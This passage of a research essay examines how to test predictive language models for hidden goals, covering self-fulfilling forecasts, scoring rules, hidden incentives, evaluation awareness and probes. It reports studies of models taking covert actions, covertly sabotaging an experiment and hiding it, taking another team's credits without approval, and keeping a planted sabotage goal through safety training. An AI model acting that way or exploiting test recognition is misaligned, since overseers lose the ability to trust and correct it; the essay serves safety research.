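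The first stage of this method needs only samples, so porby's tester could apply it to a base model and recorded text, and could start without a list of reward functions. For each prefix, the network would have to pick out the recorded continuation from among several generated ones. A low score would mark text that the model produces too often. But the network would probably learn differences in style first, because machine writing overuses participial clauses by much more than any plausible goal would bias a base model's text. The tester would still have to check whether any other pattern in the scores favored a particular outcome.

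In *Insights from the Inverse*, an earlier study, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then recovered rewards from them. They report that the recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. To recover the rewards, they contrasted non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from the originals. This choice of examples already steers the network towards toxicity, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method could find an unknown reward.

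Both studies produce a single reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead infers a probability distribution over possible objectives, which is better when several rewards fit the same behaviour. A tester could then report, for example, that a model's text fits a preference for sales and a preference for praise about equally well.

In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues and Joselowitz and colleagues, deliberate training pushed the models towards the rewards at every step. A goal that a base model acquired by accident would probably be much weaker. Before relying on these methods to find such a goal, a tester should try them on the positive and negative controls described earlier.

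## When the model's prediction changes what happens

In the tests described so far, people wrote the text before the model predicted it, so the model couldn't affect the recorded outcome. But a forecast that people read and act on can change the outcome it predicts. In that case, the records describe what happened when nobody had seen the model's forecast, so they may not be a fair reference.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.20. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and it fails with probability 0.99. A forecast of 0.20 is accurate once the newspaper has published it, and so is a forecast of 0.99. Their expected log losses are

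−0.20 ln 0.20 − 0.80 ln 0.80 ≈ 0.50 nats

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats.

A forecaster that sought low loss would therefore publish 0.99 and cause the bank to fail. It would also be perfectly calibrated, because about 99 of every 100 such banks would fail.

A forecast that is still accurate after it is published is called a fixed point. This bank has two, so a model can give either one without making an error. For this reason, porby's argument about ideal predictors excludes such cases.

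### When a model predicts itself

porby calls such cases reflective predictions. In the extreme case, a model predicts its own output. Suppose a text says "The next word this model writes will be", and the software draws the next word from the model's probabilities. Whatever probabilities the model gives, they are accurate. If it gives "boil" and "whistle" 0.5 each, its expected loss is 0.69 nats. If it gives either word a probability of 1, the loss is zero. A model that favoured sales could choose "buy" and also have a loss of zero.

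In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby warns that training data may not determine what a model predicts when its prediction affects the outcome. If the model happens to behave in a goal-seeking way in these cases, any context of this kind becomes dangerous. He thinks the problem is easiest to see when a model predicts itself, but that even a slight influence on a person could create it.

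He suggests several things that might constrain the choice, though he presents them as open questions:

- The rest of training might carry over. A model that never steers towards outcomes in ordinary text might not start when its own forecast matters.
- The model might lack the computation to find a convenient fixed point. It would have to guess a forecast, work out how people would react, revise the forecast and repeat. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. porby doubts that this limit is enough to rule out worrying plans, and a model that writes out its reasoning first has many more steps available.
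- A model trained only on existing records has never seen its own predictions in them. It has to form a picture of itself from the outside, as it would of any other forecaster. If an article says that the newspaper's forecasts are usually cautious, for example, that points towards 0.20.

porby also asks whether developers could settle the matter with training data, perhaps trillions of examples in which a predictor picks a simple and harmless fixed point. Another option is to use models only in areas such as mathematical proof, where they would not have to predict other predictors. He calls this a big sacrifice because reflection turns up in so many places.

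### Would the comparison with real text catch it?

porby's claim that his test would catch a model steering towards predictable outcomes came with two conditions: enough coverage, and a model that isn't already strongly adversarial. The bank example shows where the claim holds and where it fails.

Suppose the tester has old newspaper bulletins that each describe a bank, give an analyst's published forecast and report what happened. The analysts always wrote 0.20, and 20% of the banks failed. The tester cuts each bulletin just before the forecast. If a model writes 0.99 in a tenth of its continuations and then describes the consequences accurately, 27.9% of the banks in its continuations will fail. The reward gap for failures is 0.079, which takes about 450 pairs to detect at the usual 80% power. A rule that measures how predictable the outcome is would show a gap of 0.044 nats.

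The claim holds in this easy case. The forecast in each bulletin belongs to an analyst, and an accurate model would write 0.20. Training would already have penalised the biased model by about 0.105 nats per bulletin for departing from that. The model has a free choice only when people will read its own forecast, a situation no old bulletin can include. A model could therefore continue every bulletin accurately and still give 0.99 when the newspaper asks for its forecast.

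Such a model could give different answers just because it takes account of who will read them, without trying to hide anything from the tester.

The tester could try to fill the gap in coverage by publishing the model's forecasts and waiting. If the model gives every bank a 0.99 probability of failure, 99% of them will fail. The new records then agree with the model's continuations, and the reward gap is zero. Comparing these banks with those in the old bulletins gives a gap of 0.79 for failures, but this doesn't show that the model preferred failure or predictability. Its published forecast might have been 0.60 by mistake, then corrected to 0.99 after the banks failed.

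A better test uses situations in which different preferences lead to different fixed points. Suppose a second bank fails with probability 0.01 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.80 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.80 are both fixed points, but the outcome is more predictable at 0.01, where the bank very likely survives.

| Forecaster | First bank | Second bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeks low loss | 0.99 | 0.01 |
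| Favours failure | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Favours survival | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Starts with a low number and corrects it | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The last two forecasters give the same answers, but the tester can separate them by asking for the chance of survival instead. The one that favours survival will now give high numbers, while the one that starts with a low number will give low ones and cause a run on both banks.

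Real banks are unsuitable for this, so the tester can invent a market, let a program determine how depositors react, and show the model a series of earlier forecasts and their results. Because the tester knows the reactions, they can calculate every fixed point and don't need recorded text as a reference. A model's choices in an invented market might differ from its choices in a real one, but they would still be evidence about a case the basic comparison can't cover.

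### Why a model might prefer predictable outcomes

Hubinger and colleagues are less hopeful than porby that the rest of training will settle these choices. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that training on historical data gives a model no incentive either to consider the effects of its predictions or to ignore them, because the model has never influenced that data and the data contains no case in which its prediction should have had an effect but didn't. The data does include people reasoning about how others will react to their forecasts, and a model could learn to reason that way about its own.

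They worry most about a model that looks for fixed points. Even if its only goal is to make its current prediction accurate, it has a reason to choose an outcome that its forecast will make almost certain. They note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", and highly predictable worlds are often bad. They don't assume that models will generally maximise accuracy in this way, but they consider it plausible and dangerous.

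People may act on a forecast that leads to disaster because it is in their individual interest. Once the newspaper publishes 0.99, each depositor is better off withdrawing their money, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people did refuse to act on such forecasts, the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good.

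The paper's proposed remedies try to remove the forecast's influence. In one, people commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number, then ask the model to predict what happens in that case. For the first bank, the accurate answer would be the failure rate without a published forecast. But other AI systems might still guess what the model would have said and act on that. An unlikely random number could also make the model suspect that someone had tampered with the generator. The paper concludes that users would probably have to ask for predictions about a world with no powerful AI systems.

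porby has considered a similar idea, in which a model gives the forecast it would give if it had no influence. The difficulty is that this forecast can be wrong once people read it. Suppose a third bank fails with probability 0.60 if nobody intervenes, but regulators rescue it whenever the published forecast is 0.5 or more, which cuts the risk to 0.05. A forecast of 0.60 is accurate only if it remains secret. In fact, no single forecast for this bank is accurate after publication, because any number below 0.5 leads to a risk of 0.60 and any other number leads to a risk of 0.05.

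### Scoring rules

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

Without it, a proper scoring rule can reward a false forecast even when only one forecast would turn out to be accurate. Suppose that each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to a bank's risk of failure, and that 30% is the only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting risk. A forecaster that takes its influence into account gets the lowest expected log loss by publishing 24.8%, which makes the real risk 29.0%. The expected loss is then 0.606 nats, compared with 0.611 for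 the honest forecast of 30%, because the lower forecast makes the bank's survival slightly more certain.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. It also shows that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome some probability is almost never exactly accurate. The first bank is an exception because its depositors react only when the forecast crosses 0.5, so a small change in the forecast has no effect on them.

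The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, using a quadratic scoring rule. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

"Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules" proves that, for a question with two possible answers, a suitable scoring rule can make the error in the highest-scoring forecast as small as desired if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. But such a rule is impractical because it has to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper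 scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Changing the scoring rule therefore doesn't look promising for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

When there are several fixed points, even the special two-outcome rules leave a forecaster preferring the one with the highest or the lowest probability of failure, depending on the rule. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the world, but its model has only two outcomes and includes audits.

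These results apply to a forecaster that chooses its forecast based on the effects it will have. Gradient descent on log loss only fits the model to the outcome that occurred, and doesn't calculate how a different forecast would have changed that outcome. If the model's forecast for the first bank starts at 0.30, about 20% of such banks fail, so training lowers the forecast to 0.20. It stays there, although 0.99 would have a much lower loss. If the forecast starts at 0.60, training raises it to 0.99.

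Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts without favouring any particular fixed point. In their bank run example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the risk it causes leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6, and 0.9 from any above it.

This is good support for porby's view that predictive training doesn't encourage a model to steer the world, even if its forecasts affect later training data. The result can still be harmful, since a model that happens to start at 0.60 causes the bank to fail. The incentive to steer can also return if developers choose between models by their results. Suppose they train ten copies, each publishing forecasts for its own set of banks, and five settle at 0.20 and five at 0.99. If the developers keep the copy with the lowest loss, they will keep one that causes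 bank failures.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call it auto-induced distributional shift when a system changes the data it later receives. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system behaves as though it didn't exist, and they built two very simple tests to find out when the incentive stays hidden.

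In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the first number from 1 to about 1.25, but lowers the later error on the second from 1 to 0. A model passes if it predicts zero anyway.

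In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Agents trained to consider only the immediate reward should therefore defect every time. Cooperation would show that an agent had learned to give up immediate reward for a later one.

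Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed both tests, especially when replacements were frequent. The loss and the reward had not changed, but selection favoured the copies that were benefiting from their earlier behaviour.

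Selection wasn't the only cause of failure. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the second test in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It too was supposed to consider only the immediate reward. But the agent usually repeated its previous move, so it learned about defection mostly from rounds that followed defection, where defecting earned −0.5, and about cooperation mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, where cooperating earned 0. This could make cooperation seem as good as defection. A system can therefore act as if it were planning ahead because of a correlation in its training data.

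To fix the problem, Krueger and colleagues moved the copies between separate environments, so that the benefit of a copy's behaviour went to a different copy. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly its level under ordinary training, but cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent replacement.

The same fix didn't work well in a more realistic simulation, in which a system learned to predict which news articles users would click. Each recommendation made users more interested in that topic and changed how likely they were to return. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. A tester who finds no such behaviour in a small language model should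 therefore be cautious about assuming that larger ones lack it.

These experiments used small systems that learned while interacting with their environment. Developers don't create the same incentive when they choose between language models by their loss on a fixed set of recorded text, because no model can change that text. They could create it by choosing models based on how they perform with live users.

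### Applying the test to language models

One of the paper's authors later proposed using the prisoner's dilemma test to check whether pretrained language models ignore the consequences of their predictions. This is difficult because the test was designed for learning algorithms, and a finished model has no reward in the game. The tester can explain the rewards in the prompt, but the result may depend heavily on the wording. Or they can fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding only the current round. The author would regard a failure after such fine-tuning as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign. I think that conclusion is too strong, since Q-learning failed the test because of a simple correlation.

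A commenter raised the more basic objection that a language model might cooperate because it is predicting a character who plans ahead. No current method reliably distinguishes this from the model's own behaviour. Here the tester has no recorded continuation to help separate a goal in the text from a goal in the model, and so doesn't know how much cooperation an accurate prediction would contain.

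The commenter suggested looking for behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. The author suggested using prompts far from the training data, such as ones in an invented language, so that the model couldn't imitate a familiar kind of character. Neither approach is conclusive, because a habit can also appear in many contexts, and a model that cooperates in an invented language may have misunderstood the rules. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. No one seems to have published results from running this test on a language model.

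*Conditioning Predictive Models* contains a simpler idea that a tester could try on current models. The tester tells the model that they will follow its answer, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then asks again, this time saying that they will ignore the answer. A model that steers towards predictable outcomes should name simpler experiments when it believes its answer will be followed.

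Comparing the two versions controls for a general preference for simple experiments, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection. People might also suggest something simpler if they knew that someone would carry it out, and a model that predicts people's answers would do the same. The tester could ask people both versions of the question and compare the change in their choices with the change in the model's. If both become simpler by the same amount, the model may just be imitating people. If only the model's choices become simpler, imitation is a less likely explanation, and the tester can repeat the question with experiments whose simplest version has a less predictable result.

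## What a clean result does not show

Suppose a tester finds no sizeable gap under any of the reward functions tested, and a positive control shows that the scoring and statistics work. The model may have no goal, or it may have one that those reward functions don't cover, that shows only in rare contexts, or that it lacks the ability to pursue. The tester can reduce these risks by using more reward functions, more sequences and a larger model, but this won't help if the goal affects the output only in situations that differ from every test.

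### Agreement on the tested sequences

Two models might both continue reviews, letters and chess games with perfect accuracy. One is just as accurate on everything else, but when the other manages a company's servers, it gives slightly too much probability to commands that keep it running. If the test set contains no records of server management, both models give the same probability to every continuation in it. The results then can't distinguish the two models, whether the tester uses 400 pairs or 4 million.

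*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, and nobody could have noticed this without moving the coin.

The researchers study models that try to please whatever grades them. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves exactly like one pursuing the intended objective. The researchers therefore fine-tune models on invented documents that change the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that pleasing the grader conflicts with pursuing the intended objective.

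porby makes a similar point about deceptive agents in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, where he writes that "the dangerous behavior is intentionally not where you're looking". With the coin, the gap in the tests was an accident. A deceptive agent's own choices determine where its goal shows, so a broader sample of ordinary situations may be no more revealing than a narrow one.

### How far porby's reply carries

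porby's reply is that predictive training is unlikely to produce a model like this. A misaligned goal that formed gradually would raise the loss before the model could conceal it, as explained earlier. One that formed suddenly would have to be complete from the start, with both a drive to survive training and the ability to influence it. porby calls this an extremely small target, and he doubts that such an agent would last even then.

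He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent trained by reinforcement learning behaves well in every situation anyone checks and badly in others. A second model learns only to predict the agent's recorded behaviour. Because the records contain no bad behaviour, a tester cannot find the deception in them, and the second model will very probably not reproduce it.

This argument is persuasive if the agent's good behaviour contains no trace of the rest of its behaviour. But good predictors infer a lot about authors from small clues. If the agent's harmless text differed slightly from other harmless text, a predictor might learn to continue it as a deceptive author would. porby makes an exception for contrived examples and pathological training data, but that exception may be too narrow.

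Predictive training can also teach a model to expect bad behaviour from AI systems. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about AI misalignment increased misaligned behaviour. This doesn't refute porby, because the model may just be predicting the kind of AI system the documents describe. But a developer who turns the model into an assistant may still get the bad behaviour. If the test sequences came from similar documents, the reward gap would be close to zero.

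The reply is much weaker for models given further training by reinforcement learning. Predictive training normally comes first, so it can't remove a goal that a model acquires later. porby asks how much reinforcement learning it would take before a predictor showed a goal of its own. He also suggests training a model by reinforcement learning until it clearly pursues goals, then switching to prediction alone and watching how its behaviour changes. This would test whether training on log loss removes existing goals, which the argument about how goals form doesn't settle.

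Models with such further training have already shown unwanted behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers put the models in situations where secretly breaking a rule would be useful, but never told them to break it. o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. These figures don't show that reinforcement learning was the cause or that either model had a lasting goal, and the researchers found no evidence that the models were pursuing longer-term misaligned goals on their own initiative. But Apollo Research reports, in its summary of the later study by Højmark and colleagues, that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases reward-seeking. A clean result for a base model is therefore weak evidence about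 the assistant that developers make from it.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes signs of a test in the context. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

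If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can change. In experiments with o3, researchers found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less likely. Training o3 to avoid such actions cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%, but mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing the tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning about grading and oversight had also increased in newer models during capabilities-focused training.

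Later figures vary widely with the model and the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines 3,000 outputs from each of six open models on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. A judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and most of the signs it did find were weak or ambiguous. The study is useful for porby's purpose because it also covers several training stages of Olmo 3 7B. Some sign appeared in 0.5% of the base model's outputs, 3.7% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 2.5% after further training on preferences.

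The base model's low rate of mentioning tests is mildly reassuring, but a model can respond to a feature of the context without mentioning it. Mentions are also hard to interpret, because a base model that writes that something looks like a test may be predicting what a character would say.

### Why real prefixes help

Using real text can make a test harder for the model to recognise. A letter from 2015 was not written for a tester, and a base model's training data includes many similar letters. At the first generated token, the model may therefore have no way to tell the test from any other text. Sheahan and Carroll point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that hand-written prompts can be recognisable as tests. Williams and colleagues built their deployment simulation from real conversations partly to reduce this problem.

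Even with real prefixes, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Preparing a collection can leave regularities that ordinary text lacks, and after the first generated token the context includes the model's own writing. Continuing a record of tool use requires simulated tool responses, which may not be realistic. Some real text also comes from tests, since people publish their attempts to catch models misbehaving.

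A recorded letter is about events that have already happened, and nobody will act on the new ending. A model whose goal affected its output only when someone might act on it could therefore continue the letter accurately, even without recognising the test. The tester can check how realistic the sequences are by asking people or a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary ones. If they can't, the model is less likely to have recognised the test, but this doesn't show how it would behave when its output has real effects.

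### Creating opportunities that real text lacks

A tester can construct situations that rarely appear in recorded text. For *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko built seven office-like tasks in which an agent works on an isolated computer with files, logs, tools and written rules. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that would help complete it. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because a team has run out of budget. The agent can follow the official procedure, which is to scale services down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

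The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times each, with ten models. They used a program to check what the agent had done to the files and services, rather than asking a judge about the model's intentions. After two manual corrections, the count was 86 uses of a shortcut in 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts most often, at a rate of 17.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16.7%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. The table shows how the versions differed, with counts derived from the reported changes in rates and the total of 86.

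| Version | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure available | 4 |
| Agent under observation | 6 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Stakes critical | 4 |
| Stakes critical and existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Official procedure blocked | 37 |

In the two versions with a permitted shortcut, the agents used it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so they were probably not just drawn to a tool that looked forbidden. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, while raising the stakes had almost none. When safe scaling left the team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

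These results show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it needs a shortcut. Ordinary records contain few situations where it does, so a comparison with real text could easily miss this dependence. But the prompt supplied the goal in each task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state that they measured what models do, not their latent goals, and they found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

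There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows how often an office worker would take the credits. An accurate predictor of office workers would sometimes take them too. Paying people to do the same tasks would provide a baseline.

The absence of shortcuts in some models' runs is weak evidence that those models never take them, because each had only 21 runs in which the official procedure was blocked. Even if the runs were independent, a model that took the shortcut 13% of the time would have a 5% chance of never taking it in 21 runs. The low rates don't seem to be explained by models recognizing that they were being tested, since the researchers found only 11 clear mentions of a test in all 1,680 runs. But they had no access to some of the models' reasoning and couldn't rule out that models recognized the test without mentioning it.

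Deliberately searching for failures can find behaviour that a fixed set of tasks would miss. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional AI company where an agent must run an experiment it has already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs. None of the other ten models acted covertly in 200 runs, although many interfered openly.

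Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, compared with at most two for any model from another company. Its sabotage was covert in 7 of the 12 runs with such a mention and 4 of the 8 without, so suspecting a test doesn't explain the sabotage. The other models' low sabotage rates don't show that those models are unlikely to sabotage. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version most likely to affect the model being tested.

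### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model can sometimes distinguish between explanations that all fit its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues, whose grid-world model picked up useless keys, also trained probes on its activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers, in this case what each square of the grid contained.

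The better of two kinds of probe was right for about 70% of squares. Its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map recovered by the probe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on this map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the grid. A behavioural score would have counted these moves as a lack of goal-directedness.

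The figure may partly reflect chance, because on a grid with few walls two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a mistaken move can happen to be correct on an inaccurate map. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position for the agent or the goal, the model's moves changed only if they altered all the layers at once. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use at that point, so the study doesn't establish that the recovered map caused the moves.

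Testers can also use probes to look for plans. A second kind of probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. At best, it predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. A tester could use a similar probe to look for signs of a later outcome before it appears in the text. In a predictor, though, the plan might belong to the chess player or salesman in the text rather than to the model.

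Arghal and colleagues had correct answers for training their probes because they knew what every square contained. Someone looking for an unknown goal has no such answers, but they could practise on models with planted goals. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a copy of o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The copy also became much more likely to take covert actions unrelated to this goal. In porby's test, a reward function for general dishonesty might therefore detect a goal that nobody had listed.

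The researchers then trained the same copy against covert behaviour. This largely suppressed the hidden goal, but the model still acted on it in some cases under further adversarial testing. Someone who stopped after the first round of tests could have reported a nearly clean result for a model with a known hidden goal.

Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from these biases. A goal that a base model acquired gradually from trillions of varied tokens might leave no such concentrated trace. An auditor's success with planted goals is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well the same methods would find a natural one.

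### Why a positive result would matter more

porby expects small models to pass his test, but he would call evidence of a goal in an existing predictor "a pretty big uh oh". In July 2023, he added a note to his essay saying that he had underemphasised this reason for running the tests.

A clean result should change a researcher's estimate much less than a positive one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that large predictors acquire goals. If they do, the test has a 10% chance of giving a positive result on a small model. If they don't, it has a 2% chance of giving a false positive. After a clean result, the researcher's estimate falls only from 5% to 4.6%. After a positive result, it rises to 21%.

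The clean result is such weak evidence because small models would probably pass either way. If the researcher can test a large model with a method that would detect a goal 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 2.1% and a positive one raises it to 61%. A positive result is this strong only if false alarms are rare. In the small-model example, if ordinary errors caused a false alarm 10% of the time, a positive result would leave the probability at 5%.

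porby also asks whether chance could lead one predictor to acquire a goal while another, trained in the same way, did not. If so, a clean result for one model would be only weak evidence about the next. He would like to see comparisons between different architectures and training methods, including some that encourage the network to search or plan internally. He accepts that it is much harder to rule out bad outcomes entirely than to show that current methods don't naturally lead to them, but he thinks enough evidence of the second kind would still be comforting.

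### What to disclose

Other researchers can use a clean result only if they know what the test could have detected. A report should therefore include:

- the exact model, its size and every stage of its training, including any reinforcement learning;
- the source and dates of the sequences, how the tester selected and cut them, and which situations they leave out;
- every reward function, including any that the tester abandoned or added after seeing the output;
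- the gap and confidence interval for each reward function, with the number of pairs and the sampling settings;
- the weakest planted goal that the same procedure detected, and how the tester planted it;
- evidence that the model has the abilities that each suspected goal would require;
- how the tester looked for recognition of the test, how often it appeared, and what the method could have missed.
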